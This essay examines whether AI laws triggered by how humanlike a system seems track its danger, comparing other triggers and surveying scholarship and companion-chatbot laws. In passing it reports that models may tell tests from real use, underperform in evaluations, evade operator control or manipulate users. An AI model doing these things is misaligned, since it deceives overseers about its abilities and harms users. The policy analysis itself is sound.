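# Does regulating AI by how humanlike it seems track how dangerous it is?

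## What it means for a rule to track danger

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to specify which systems they cover, since duties that suit a model able to break into computer networks would make no sense for a spam filter. The property that brings a system under a rule is its legal trigger. Some triggers are based on resemblance to people, either because a system seems human to the person using it or because it matches human abilities. Others are based on how much computation went into training the system, its results in a test for some dangerous ability, or the setting in which people use it. Lawmakers cannot observe danger directly, so they use something observable as a proxy. How well resemblance works as a proxy, compared with the alternatives, is mostly an empirical question, but answering it requires some definitions and a way to measure how well a trigger tracks danger.

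### Two senses of "humanlike"

People use "humanlike" for two properties, and a system can have either without the other. The first, surface humanlikeness, is how human a system seems to the person using it, through its conversation, voice, appearance, or expressed emotion and personality. The second is the ability to do what people do at least as well as they do it. A rule or measure that classifies systems by this ability uses a human-ability yardstick.

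ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, seemed humanlike but had little ability. It followed simple rules, often turning a user's statement back into a question, yet some users believed it understood them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the "ELIZA effect", named after the program, in which people read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into software than its mechanisms justify. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the opposite case. It beat the best human players but could not hold a conversation, and it only output moves, which a person then played on the board.

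Professionals mix the two up as well. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 US technology workers in late 2023 and deliberately didn't define "humanlikeness" for them. Many participants talked about fluent back-and-forth conversation or chatbots that apologize for mistakes. But a product manager brought up Tesla's self-driving features, and a machine-learning engineer brought up AlphaGo because it defied expectations. Díaz and colleagues call "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, a single label with several meanings.

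They also distinguish humanlike design from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Design can encourage anthropomorphism without guaranteeing it, and people also anthropomorphize things not designed to seem human. One participant saw personalities in car headlights. A rule about design features would therefore cover different products than a rule about what users believe.

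### Hazard, risk and harm

Harm here means injury or loss. A hazard is a system's capacity to cause harm, whether or not the harm has happened. Risk is how likely a hazard is to lead to harm in a given use, and how severe that harm would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

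A model that can write working attack code is a hazard from the day its training ends. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and what an attacker could target with it, so it may be close to zero on a locked server in a research laboratory. Harm occurs only if an attack succeeds. Díaz and colleagues apply the same distinction to anthropomorphism. They treat it as a hazard, a condition with the potential for harm, and note that it can also have benefits, such as helping people judge how far to trust a system.

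Four kinds of AI hazard cover most of what these laws try to prevent. One is harm through the relationship with a user. Companion chatbots, which sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user, now have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. This kind of hazard also includes manipulation, which means changing what someone believes or does without that person's full awareness.

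A second family of dangers is help with deliberate misuse, especially in computer intrusion and biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Loss of human control is a separate family, in which a system begins to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

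The remaining kind of harm is wrong decisions about people, in hiring, housing, health care, public benefits or criminal justice. The system at fault may be a simple statistical scoring system with no conversational ability.

### Four kinds of trigger

A rule can be triggered by either of two kinds of resemblance to humans. It may cover chatbots that a user could mistake for a person, or systems that reach human-level performance. Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" usually rely on the second kind. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

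Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers). A compute rule covers models trained with more than a set amount, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models have typically used most of their training compute in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later refinement and from letting models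 compute for longer when they answer. A count of training operations doesn't include the computation used to answer.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specific harmful thing. Testers might test the model on a practice computer network, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory task with the model and with only the internet. They often use human performance as a reference point, so these evaluations overlap somewhat with general comparisons of models and people. But testers choose tasks that require the skills needed to cause a particular harm, whereas a general comparison also includes skills such as poetry and chess.

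Deployment context means who uses a system, where, on whom and for what decision. One office might use a model to summarize meetings while another uses the same model to rank job applicants, and a rule based on context could put duties only on the office that ranks applicants.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group advising the state, sorts possible thresholds for AI rules by what they measure: the developer's size, the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's test results, or its impact once people use it. Resemblance to people is not on the list. The report advises against using developer size, because a small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It also notes that these measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results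 require a finished model and impact requires actual users. A rule therefore can't use a measurement available only after launch to decide who must follow special procedures for training data. The parts of surface humanlikeness also become known at different times. A designer picks a name and a voice early on, but it becomes clear whether users treat the product as a someone only once they are using it.

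Researchers disagree about which measure to use. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper urging the large machine-learning conference to help settle such disputes, reports that some researchers defend compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some accept them only in combination with a more direct measure of risk. Part of the trouble is that compute is easy to add up for anyone with the training records but may be a poor indicator of risk, while data on how people use a model after release may be a good indicator but are hard to get.

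### Scoring a trigger like a medical test

A trigger sorts systems into covered and not covered, much as a screening test sorts patients. The established way to judge a screening test in medicine is to count its misses and false alarms. For a trigger, a miss is a dangerous system that it leaves out, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it covers.

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate the method with prostate cancer. Their data cover 2,162 men, each with a biopsy result, which counts as the truth, and a cheaper measure, the level of a protein in the blood divided by the size of the prostate. At a cut-off of 0.08, the measure flagged 489 of the 499 men who had significant cancer, or 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, or 84%. Of all the men it flagged, 26% had significant cancer, compared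 with 23% of the whole group.

The same arithmetic applies to a legal trigger. In a made-up example, suppose 100 AI systems are on the market and 20 of them are hazardous. The trigger catches 30 systems, of which 10 are hazardous.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger applies | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Trigger does not apply | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The trigger covers 10 of the 20 hazardous systems, a sensitivity of 50%, and excludes 60 of the 80 harmless ones, a specificity of 75%. Of the 30 systems it covers, a third are hazardous (its positive predictive value), compared with 20% of all systems. The trigger is therefore better than random selection, since 30 systems picked at random would include 6 hazardous ones on average. But it misses half the hazardous systems, and two thirds of the systems it covers are harmless.

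*From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a tutorial on diagnostic tests, recommends summarizing a test's accuracy with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A score of zero is no better than chance, and a score of one is perfect. The invented trigger scores 0.25, and the prostate measure at its 0.08 cut-off scores only about 0.14 despite its 98% sensitivity. The index weights the two error rates equally, but a lawmaker may have good reason to weight them differently.

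Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. With a cut-off of 0.05, the prostate researchers got a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%. With a cut-off of 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. A legislature that lowers a compute threshold likewise gets fewer misses but more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which depends on what the rule requires of developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds on this ground. If a developer whose model crosses the threshold only has to register it with the government, a false alarm does very little harm. If the developer may not deploy the model, justifying the rule requires carefully weighing its drawbacks and benefits.

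The rarity of hazardous systems matters just as much. If the invented trigger, with the same 50% and 75%, is applied to 1,000 systems of which 20 are hazardous, it flags 10 of the hazardous systems and 245 harmless ones. The share of flagged systems that are hazardous drops from a third to about 4%. A trigger that works tolerably among a few dozen of the most advanced models could be nearly useless across all software with a chat window.

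A trigger's overall sensitivity can also hide large differences between types of hazard. Say that 10 of the 20 hazardous systems in the first example are companion chatbots that make users dependent, and the other 10 are tools for breaking into networks. If the trigger flagged nine of the chatbots and one of the intrusion tools, its sensitivity would still be 50%. It would be an excellent trigger for a rule on emotional dependence but a bad one for a rule on cyberattacks. This difference supports the default recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which is to match the threshold to the aim of the rule.

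No procedure establishes beyond dispute which AI systems are hazardous, so researchers rely on capability tests, trials with users and records of what went wrong after release. Each has gaps. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Dangerous-capability evaluations are also one of the triggers being compared, so treating their results as the true measure of danger would be circular and would make that trigger appear to track danger very well.

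### Avoidance and causation

A company may well redesign a product in response to a legal cut-off, so a trigger that scored well when the law was drafted can score badly two years later. A tumor does not change its chemistry in response to a clinic's cut-off, so medicine mostly does without two further tests that a legal trigger needs: whether developers can easily avoid the trigger, and whether it causes the hazard or merely occurs alongside it.

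*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalizes the problem. A person with features *x* faces a decision rule *f* and can change those features by some action *a*, at a cost *c*. She picks the action that maximizes *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the benefit of a better decision minus the cost of obtaining it. Her response counts as gaming if it changes the decision but not the quality the rule was supposed to detect, and as improvement if it changes both for the better.

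Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to pass the screen will become more skilled. But if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skills.

A developer that wants to avoid a rule for AI systems that seem human can remove the features that trigger it, but this reduces the danger only if those features contribute to it. Such a rule would cover an AI agent that can break into computer networks and has a first name and a warm voice. The developer could easily remove the name and voice, and the agent would then fall outside the rule but break into networks just as well as before. The result would be different for a companion chatbot whose declarations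 of affection make users dependent on it. Removing them would take the chatbot outside the rule and also make it less dangerous, but the developer would lose revenue because the affection was what customers came for. Whether declared affection really makes users dependent would have to be tested in trials with users.

We should still expect some correlation between how humanlike a system seems and how dangerous its abilities are. Bengio and colleagues list fluent conversation and writing code among the things that current general-purpose systems do well, and a model acquires both from training on large bodies of data. A system that talks like a person is therefore more likely than a spreadsheet to be able to write attack code. But neither ability produces the other, so a developer can hide a model's conversational ability without removing its ability to write code.

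All of the other triggers can be avoided too. A developer can get much of a stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute by training a small model on the stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation. A model may perform below its real ability in an evaluation. With deployment context, much depends on who decides whether the rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, most may conclude that it does not.

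A trigger that only correlates with danger can still work. Miller and colleagues prove that a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature can lead to real improvement if changing the underlying cause along with the feature is easier than faking the feature alone. A model's score on a network-intrusion test is such a feature, because it reflects the ability that causes break-ins but does not cause them itself. If the test is hard to fool, the easiest way to lower the score may be to remove that ability from the model, which would make the model less dangerous.

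Correlates can also fail when nobody is cheating. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it to guide decisions. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways this happens. Their adversarial case is the kind of gaming just described. In their causal case, someone acts on a proxy that does not produce the outcome, and no adversary is needed. A government would make this mistake if it required every chatbot to sound mechanical, got full and honest compliance from the industry, and then expected cyberattacks to decline.

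## The legal and philosophical arguments about resemblance

Legal scholars were arguing about humanlike machines well before chatbots became common. At first they wrote about robots, mostly warning lawmakers and judges that a machine's appearance might mislead them.

### The android fallacy

Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, presented "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" at a Miami conference in 2012. They define a robot as a constructed system that shows physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive, a definition that does not depend on human shape. They use the term "android fallacy" for the mistaken idea that robots are just like people, and that a humanoid robot therefore differs from other robots in a way that matters to the law.

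Courts usually handle a new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers. In a review of Richards and Smart's essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Herbert Burkert highlights its example of wiretapping. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that a wiretap was not a search because the agents had not physically entered anyone's home. That poor comparison left telephone calls without constitutional protection for almost four decades, until the Court abandoned it in 1967. Richards and Smart expect similar trouble if courts compare robots to people. They think that the more human a robot looks and acts, the more readily people will believe it has free will, and the less they will hold its designers responsible.

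Engineers themselves encourage the comparison. Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, a news item about the essay, quotes its remark that even researchers call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles. Smart saw even a sophisticated, autonomous robot as just a "really, really fancy hammer". Open Rights Group's conference report, *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, gives his explanation for why machines can seem to have moods. A robot's sensors detect differences that people can't, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the lighting. The robot is responding to a different input, but a person who notices no difference sees it behave differently from one day to the next and takes this for moodiness.

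The hammer comparison is less convincing now than when Richards and Smart made it. They conceded that as a system becomes more autonomous, it gets harder to connect a user's command with what the robot eventually does. But this is as true of a warehouse robot as of an android, so it doesn't support a special rule for androids.

Their argument is narrower than it may seem, though. It opposes treating humanlike machines as something close to persons, because that would let the makers avoid responsibility. A law that puts extra duties on the makers of humanlike products would instead increase their responsibility. The essay gives good reason to doubt that a human shape makes the robot itself more dangerous, but the shape may also change how people behave around the robot.

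Ryan Calo, another law professor, argues that these reactions matter to the law. Robots feel like social actors to people more than any earlier technology did, and soldiers sometimes put themselves in danger to save a military robot. In that case, how the machine seems to people contributes to a physical risk. Calo also imagines a vandal who attacks a humanlike robot and injures a person by mistake. When a blow meant for one person lands on another, the law often treats the attacker as having intended to hit the second person. Calo sees an argument for treating the vandal the same way, but the argument would not apply if the vandal had been attacking a wall.

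Much of the later scholarship on the android fallacy concerns legal personhood, the status of having rights and duties. *I, Robot?* (2024), a book chapter, argues that fiction distorts much of this debate. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes two arguments for making AI systems legal persons. Some advocates want to close a gap in accountability, so that an autonomous system that can cause harm can also be held liable. Others start from the prospect of AI that people can't distinguish from a human in reasoning and communication. Only the second argument is open to the charge of the android fallacy, because the first doesn't require AI to resemble humans. Companies, for example, are legal persons without resembling humans.

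### Definitions by shape and rules on conduct

Statutes raise a problem similar to that of courtroom comparisons, because their drafters must define "robot". Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition exists. They expect even careful definitions to cover too much, cover too little or soon become irrelevant. California legislators, for example, wanted to curb influence campaigns by social media bots, but in Casey and Lemley's view they defined "bot" so broadly that carrying a smartphone might make a person one. Federal car safety standards have the opposite defect. They are written for cars with human drivers, so they may exclude self-driving cars, which could soon be the best drivers on the road.

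Casey and Lemley want laws to regulate conduct rather than categories of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Courts can apply a law against unsafe driving, for example, without deciding whether a partly automated car is a robot. Where a law must separate robots from everything else, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If there has to be a written definition, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

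Two recent bills in the US Congress support their pessimism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) examines the Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, which is meant to reduce national security risks from humanoid robots made in certain countries. The bill covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, or any configuration "that resembles a human silhouette". But several companies now sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base, and courts would have to decide whether the bill covers these. The GUARD Act of 2026 instead covers robots that move on two or four jointed limbs, which plainly excludes wheeled and six-legged robots.

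The fear is that a robot could send data abroad or let someone control it remotely. The foundation presents no security tests of particular robots, but the argument hardly depends on them, because a robot can transmit video with or without legs. The GUARD Act's definition misses wheeled robots with the same weakness, and a manufacturer could take a robot outside the definition by replacing its legs with wheels.

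City bans on robot brothels, another of Casey and Lemley's examples, are harder to criticize in this way. Texas Standard's *Robot-Brothel Debate Has Houstonians Questioning The Morality, Future Of Sex With Devices* describes how Houston's city council extended its rules on adult arcades to "anthropomorphic devices". People objected to the human likeness itself, so the council was not using it as a proxy for a security flaw or a risk of injury. That leaves open whether the likeness does any harm. At the Miami conference, Sinziana Gutiu, then at the University of Ottawa, asked whether sex robots would teach people wrong expectations of other humans. If they do, a definition that ignored the resemblance would leave out the cause of the harm.

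A weakness of regulating conduct is that the rules may apply too late. A rule against unsafe driving applies only once somebody drives, and courts can refine a standard only when cases reach them. If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, lawmakers will not want to wait for the first case. They could regulate something earlier, such as releasing a model without testing it, but then they have to specify which models need testing, so the law again depends on defining a category of AI.

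### Defining scope by the source of the risk

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) draws six requirements for a good legal definition from European and US law and from good legislative practice, then checks existing definitions of AI against them. Many of these definitions compare machines with people. He also considers the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

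| Requirement | What it means | Schuett's finding on definitions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fails: many cover harmless systems, such as game-playing programs |
| Not under-inclusive | Includes the cases that do need it | Fails: the Turing test leaves out self-driving cars, which don't converse |
| Precise | Anyone can determine clearly whether a case is covered | Fails: many rely on human intelligence, which has no agreed definition |
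| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable: popular culture leads people to anthropomorphize AI |
| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and uses information people typically have | Debatable: courts can't run a Turing test in every case |
| Flexible | Accommodates technical progress | Passes: some definitions are decades old |

The first two requirements correspond to false alarms and misses. The other four concern whether people could apply the trigger at all, since a property might track danger very closely and still be useless in a statute.

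Schuett advises starting from the risk that a law should reduce and defining the law's scope by the causes of that risk. He sorts these causes into how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Reinforcement learning belongs to the first group, because a system trained this way may exploit loopholes in how its designers score it. Facial recognition by police is a use, and the ability to make decisions that affect someone's legal rights is a capability. One of his examples also counts against defining scope by surface humanlikeness. He compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. The two could have the same name and voice even though only the second can spend the user's money.

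However, Schuett gives his own alternative mixed scores. He judges that definitions by use can avoid being over-inclusive, but that definitions by technique or capability do not, and that all three are under-inclusive. They score better than definitions of AI mainly because they are more precise and easier to apply. He acknowledges that his scoring of the AI definitions is subjective.

To reduce the false alarms, Schuett recommends combining conditions. For example, a rule might cover facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning (training on labeled examples). But an extra condition can only shrink the set of systems covered, so it may remove false alarms but can't catch dangerous systems the rule already missed, and it may cause the rule to miss more. This rule would not cover a police system built with some other technique, even if that system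 misidentified people just as often. Schuett makes a good case that courts would find risk-based triggers easier to use than comparisons with people, but only evidence about actual systems can show whether such triggers also find more of the dangerous ones.

He applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence. He takes seriously the possibility that a system surpassing people in every area could cause humanity to lose its influence over the future, so he accepts that comparing AI with human ability may identify a real danger. But he doubts that anyone can define such generality precisely enough for a law. He suggests that laws could instead target abilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

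### Machines that pass for people

The case for regulating AI by resemblance starts with people's false beliefs about machines. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposes a law under which designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, including with another AI. The title comes from an 1865 British law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

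Walsh also mentions a closer parallel, California's ban on displaying toy guns in public unless they are clear or brightly colored. The ban is meant to keep police officers from mistaking them for real guns. A toy gun can't fire, so the hazard comes entirely from its resemblance to a real one, which may lead an officer to shoot the person holding it.

Walsh expects several kinds of harm from machines that people mistake for humans. A machine could impersonate someone its victim trusts, or a user could become attached to it. People could also have accidents because they wrongly assume that a system has human-level abilities. He worries most about people who are easily deceived, such as patients with dementia or his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through Apple's assistant Siri. When he asked Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor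 deny" its existential status.

Not all of Walsh's examples concern danger. He wants self-driving cars to carry a special plate or light because they brake and give way differently from human drivers, and he adds that if they become the better drivers, people may want human-driven cars marked instead. Online poker players would want to know whether they are playing against bots, for fairness. His law would tell people what they are dealing with. It would sort safe systems from dangerous ones poorly, but it doesn't need to do that well, since labelling a harmless system does little harm. Walsh concedes some drawbacks, because a machine that passes for human might make for better interactive fiction or a better companion for an elderly person.

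Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour. In 1926 Britain had 134,000 serious road injuries, about one for every 13 vehicles. Walsh uses this figure to show how dangerous a new technology can become, but the flag only warned people that a vehicle was coming, while the old speed limit had reduced the force of a collision.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went much further in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", published in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He called machines that pass for people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanded a ban on creating them (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). He compared them to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever ends up with it, but enough forgeries make people doubt genuine notes too, which harms everyone who uses money. Similarly, if anyone online might be a machine,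 people will stop trusting the real people they meet there, and Dennett thought democracy couldn't survive without that trust.

This kind of hazard is easy to overlook when counting misses and false alarms, because it comes from the whole population of systems, and a test of any one chatbot might find almost no harm. But Dennett offers only a prediction, with no measurements of trust. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist.

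It is also unclear what makes these people counterfeit. Dennett's best-known idea, the intentional stance, is roughly that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well. A good chatbot might meet that standard, in which case it is hard to see what it is faking. The comparison with money suggests an answer. Even a perfect forgery is counterfeit because no central bank issued it, and when a chatbot makes a promise, there may be no person to hold to account. But a chatbot clearly labeled as a machine, whose operator is accountable for what it does, would not be counterfeit in this sense. The argument is therefore much stronger against undisclosed machines than against humanlike ones.

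Disclosure rules are also difficult, partly because someone has to tell bots from people. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) examines how such rules might fare under free speech principles, including a California law against bots that sell or campaign without disclosing that they are not human. An earlier version of that bill gave platforms 72 hours to act on a report that an account was a bot. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that many accounts are run by a person and a program together, and that detection methods based on typing patterns can flag people who dictate because of a disability. Calo added in BuzzFeed News that a person accused of being a bot might have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. Placing the duty only on the operator, who knows whether the account is automated, avoids most of this problem, but dishonest operators may ignore it.

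A disclosure rule is also closer to Casey and Lemley's position than it first appears, because passing a machine off as a person to sell something is conduct, just as unsafe driving is.

### Machines that seem conscious

A user can know that a program is a machine and still respond to it as if it were a person. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and would not have needed Walsh's label to know that it was a machine, but she still asked to talk to it in private.

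In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He lists its ingredients as fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, apparent motivations, planning and autonomy. Developers could combine these within two or three years, he wrote, using existing models and ordinary code. He fears that users will become dependent or delusional, and above all that many people will campaign for AI rights. He wants companies to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious, and to build in moments that break the illusion, "perhaps by law".

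Half of Suleyman's list has little to do with appearances. Planning, autonomy and access to many tools are also what an AI agent needs to break into a network or evade its operator's control, so a system with every ingredient on the list would probably be dangerous in the ways that critics of resemblance care about. But Suleyman considers those abilities desirable if developers handle them carefully. He wants to remove the claims of feeling, which would leave those abilities in place.

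Suleyman also insists that seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident, because someone has to engineer it. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, disagrees in an IBM article. She says developers may add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and the combination can then seem conscious without anyone planning it. ELIZA is evidence for her view, since it had hardly any of Suleyman's ingredients. So is the behavior of the students Walsh watched, who quickly began to ascribe feelings to a robot dog. If the impression can arise unplanned, a rule that covers only developers who intend it will miss many cases. A rule based on users' reactions would miss fewer, but it could apply only after launch.

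Suleyman says there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and he would rather not debate whether later ones might be. But his main fear is a campaign for AI rights, and whether that would be harmful depends on the answer. It would waste moral concern if the systems feel nothing, but it is much less clearly a harm if some of them do. An essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2025) urges readers not to conflate conscious machines with those that merely seem conscious. A law requiring developers to train out every claim of experience would make the two harder to tell apart, because both would give the same denials.

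### What each side would have to find

Most of these arguments are compatible because they concern different hazards. Richards and Smart are concerned with who answers for a robot's actions, and Schuett with accidents, biased decisions and loss of control. Walsh, Dennett and Suleyman write mainly about deception and attachment. Any rule about seeming human would not cover a self-driving car that fails to notice pedestrians, and a rule about physical abilities or legal decisions might not cover a companion chatbot that makes its users dependent.

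The two groups of hazards overlap when people overestimate a machine. If a warm and confident manner leads a patient to follow bad medical advice, the cause Walsh worries about has led to an injury. Critics of regulating AI by resemblance therefore can't assume that resemblance only hurts people's feelings.

If the critics are right, how human a system seems should add almost nothing to a prediction of break-ins, misuse or wrong decisions once its abilities and use are known. Removing its name and personality should also leave its performance on harmful tasks unchanged. A correlation between fluent conversation and dangerous skill would not refute the critics, but evidence that people make more dangerous mistakes with a humanlike version of a system than with a plain one would count against them.

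Defenders of regulating AI by resemblance need evidence that people who use a humanlike version of a system are easier to deceive, more dependent on it, or more trusting than its advice deserves, compared with people who use a less humanlike version, and by enough to matter. Showing that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonely isn't enough, because lonely people may seek them out. Dennett also needs evidence that the spread of undisclosed machines makes people trust one another less.

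The remedies need their own tests. Researchers could test disclosure by telling only some users that they are talking to a machine. If those users become just as attached as the others, the trials could show that Walsh is right about the danger but wrong that disclosure would reduce it. Lawmakers would then have to look at the design features that Suleyman describes, or at particular things a chatbot does, such as pleading with a user who wants to end the conversation. A rule against pleading would regulate conduct, so it would also apply to a chatbot with a flat, mechanical voice.

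## What laws cover when they apply to systems that seem human

Most recent chatbot laws apply to a system because it seems human or forms relationships with its users, but they require the company that runs it to take specific steps, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line. A few words in each law's definitions determine which companies must take these steps.

### From deceptive accounts to lasting relationships

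California's 2018 bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, defines a bot broadly as an automated online account whose posts and other actions are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. An account that only posts discount codes would count. But an operator breaks the law only if they intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Because the law targets a kind of fraud, it does not protect a lonely user who knows that the companion on her phone is software.

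Later laws focus on that user. On November 5, 2025, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers systems with a natural-language interface that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), mentions two ways of meeting those needs: showing anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition uses the words "capable of", the developer's intentions are irrelevant.

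New York's 2025 law instead depends on design, and defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) shows that the system must do this in three ways: it remembers earlier sessions to personalize later ones, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and carries on a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these with "and", a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings falls outside the definition, even if it remembers everything and discusses the user's divorce every night. A developer could therefore avoid all of the law's duties by removing those questions, though this might reduce the user's dependence only a little.

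The two definitions differ most for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use for essays and code and sometimes for company. It writes humanlike prose, can remember past conversations and can comfort someone after a breakup, so it is arguably capable of meeting social needs. Crowell & Moring's article *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* raised this concern about SB 243, whereas Morrison Foerster read both states' laws as aimed at companionship rather than at bots that perform tasks. In New York, its developer has two defenses, since the assistant seldom asks unprompted questions about feelings and the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

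### Definitions that cover almost any conversation

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws as they stood in September 2026. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that have anthropomorphic features and sustain relationships. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, applying to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" in writing, by voice or on video.

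Under that wording, the relationship no longer matters. A general assistant is covered whatever its personality, and so is a chatbot that answers tax questions in the style of a manual, unless an exemption applies. The test still refers to resemblance, but it does very little to distinguish chatbots from each other, as opposed to from other software, because almost every chatbot based on a modern language model can hold a humanlike conversation.

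New York's second law, on users under 18, lacks even this reference to humans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers generative AI systems with a natural-language interface that provide "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The statute calls these systems "covered AI companions", but a system can qualify without serving as a companion.

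Resemblance appears instead in a list of 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The first is output suggesting that the system is human, alive or able to feel emotions. Others include claims of a personal relationship and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, citing the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that such questions were part of the 2025 law's definition of a companion and are now a banned feature. The change makes the rule harder to avoid, because a developer who drops the questions complies with one of the 12 bans and still has to comply with the other 11. The 2025 law also remains in force.

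China later narrowed the definition in its draft rules of December 2025, which covered products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that nearly all public chatbots could fit this description, since most will discuss feelings if a user brings them up. They also describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the relevant standards committee, to count an interaction as emotional if it meets two of three conditions: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. Hong's test would classify conversations rather than products, so the same assistant could fall outside the rules while fixing a spreadsheet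 and within them when the user later mentions that his wife has left.

The final Interim Measures took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that "simulate the personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons" while offering care, companionship or support (quoted in English in Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the emotional interaction must be ongoing. The Measures expressly exclude services without such interaction, including customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. A general assistant used mainly for work is therefore probably outside the rules. But its developer could not rely on calling it a "work assistant" if it also had a lasting persona that regularly consoled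 users.

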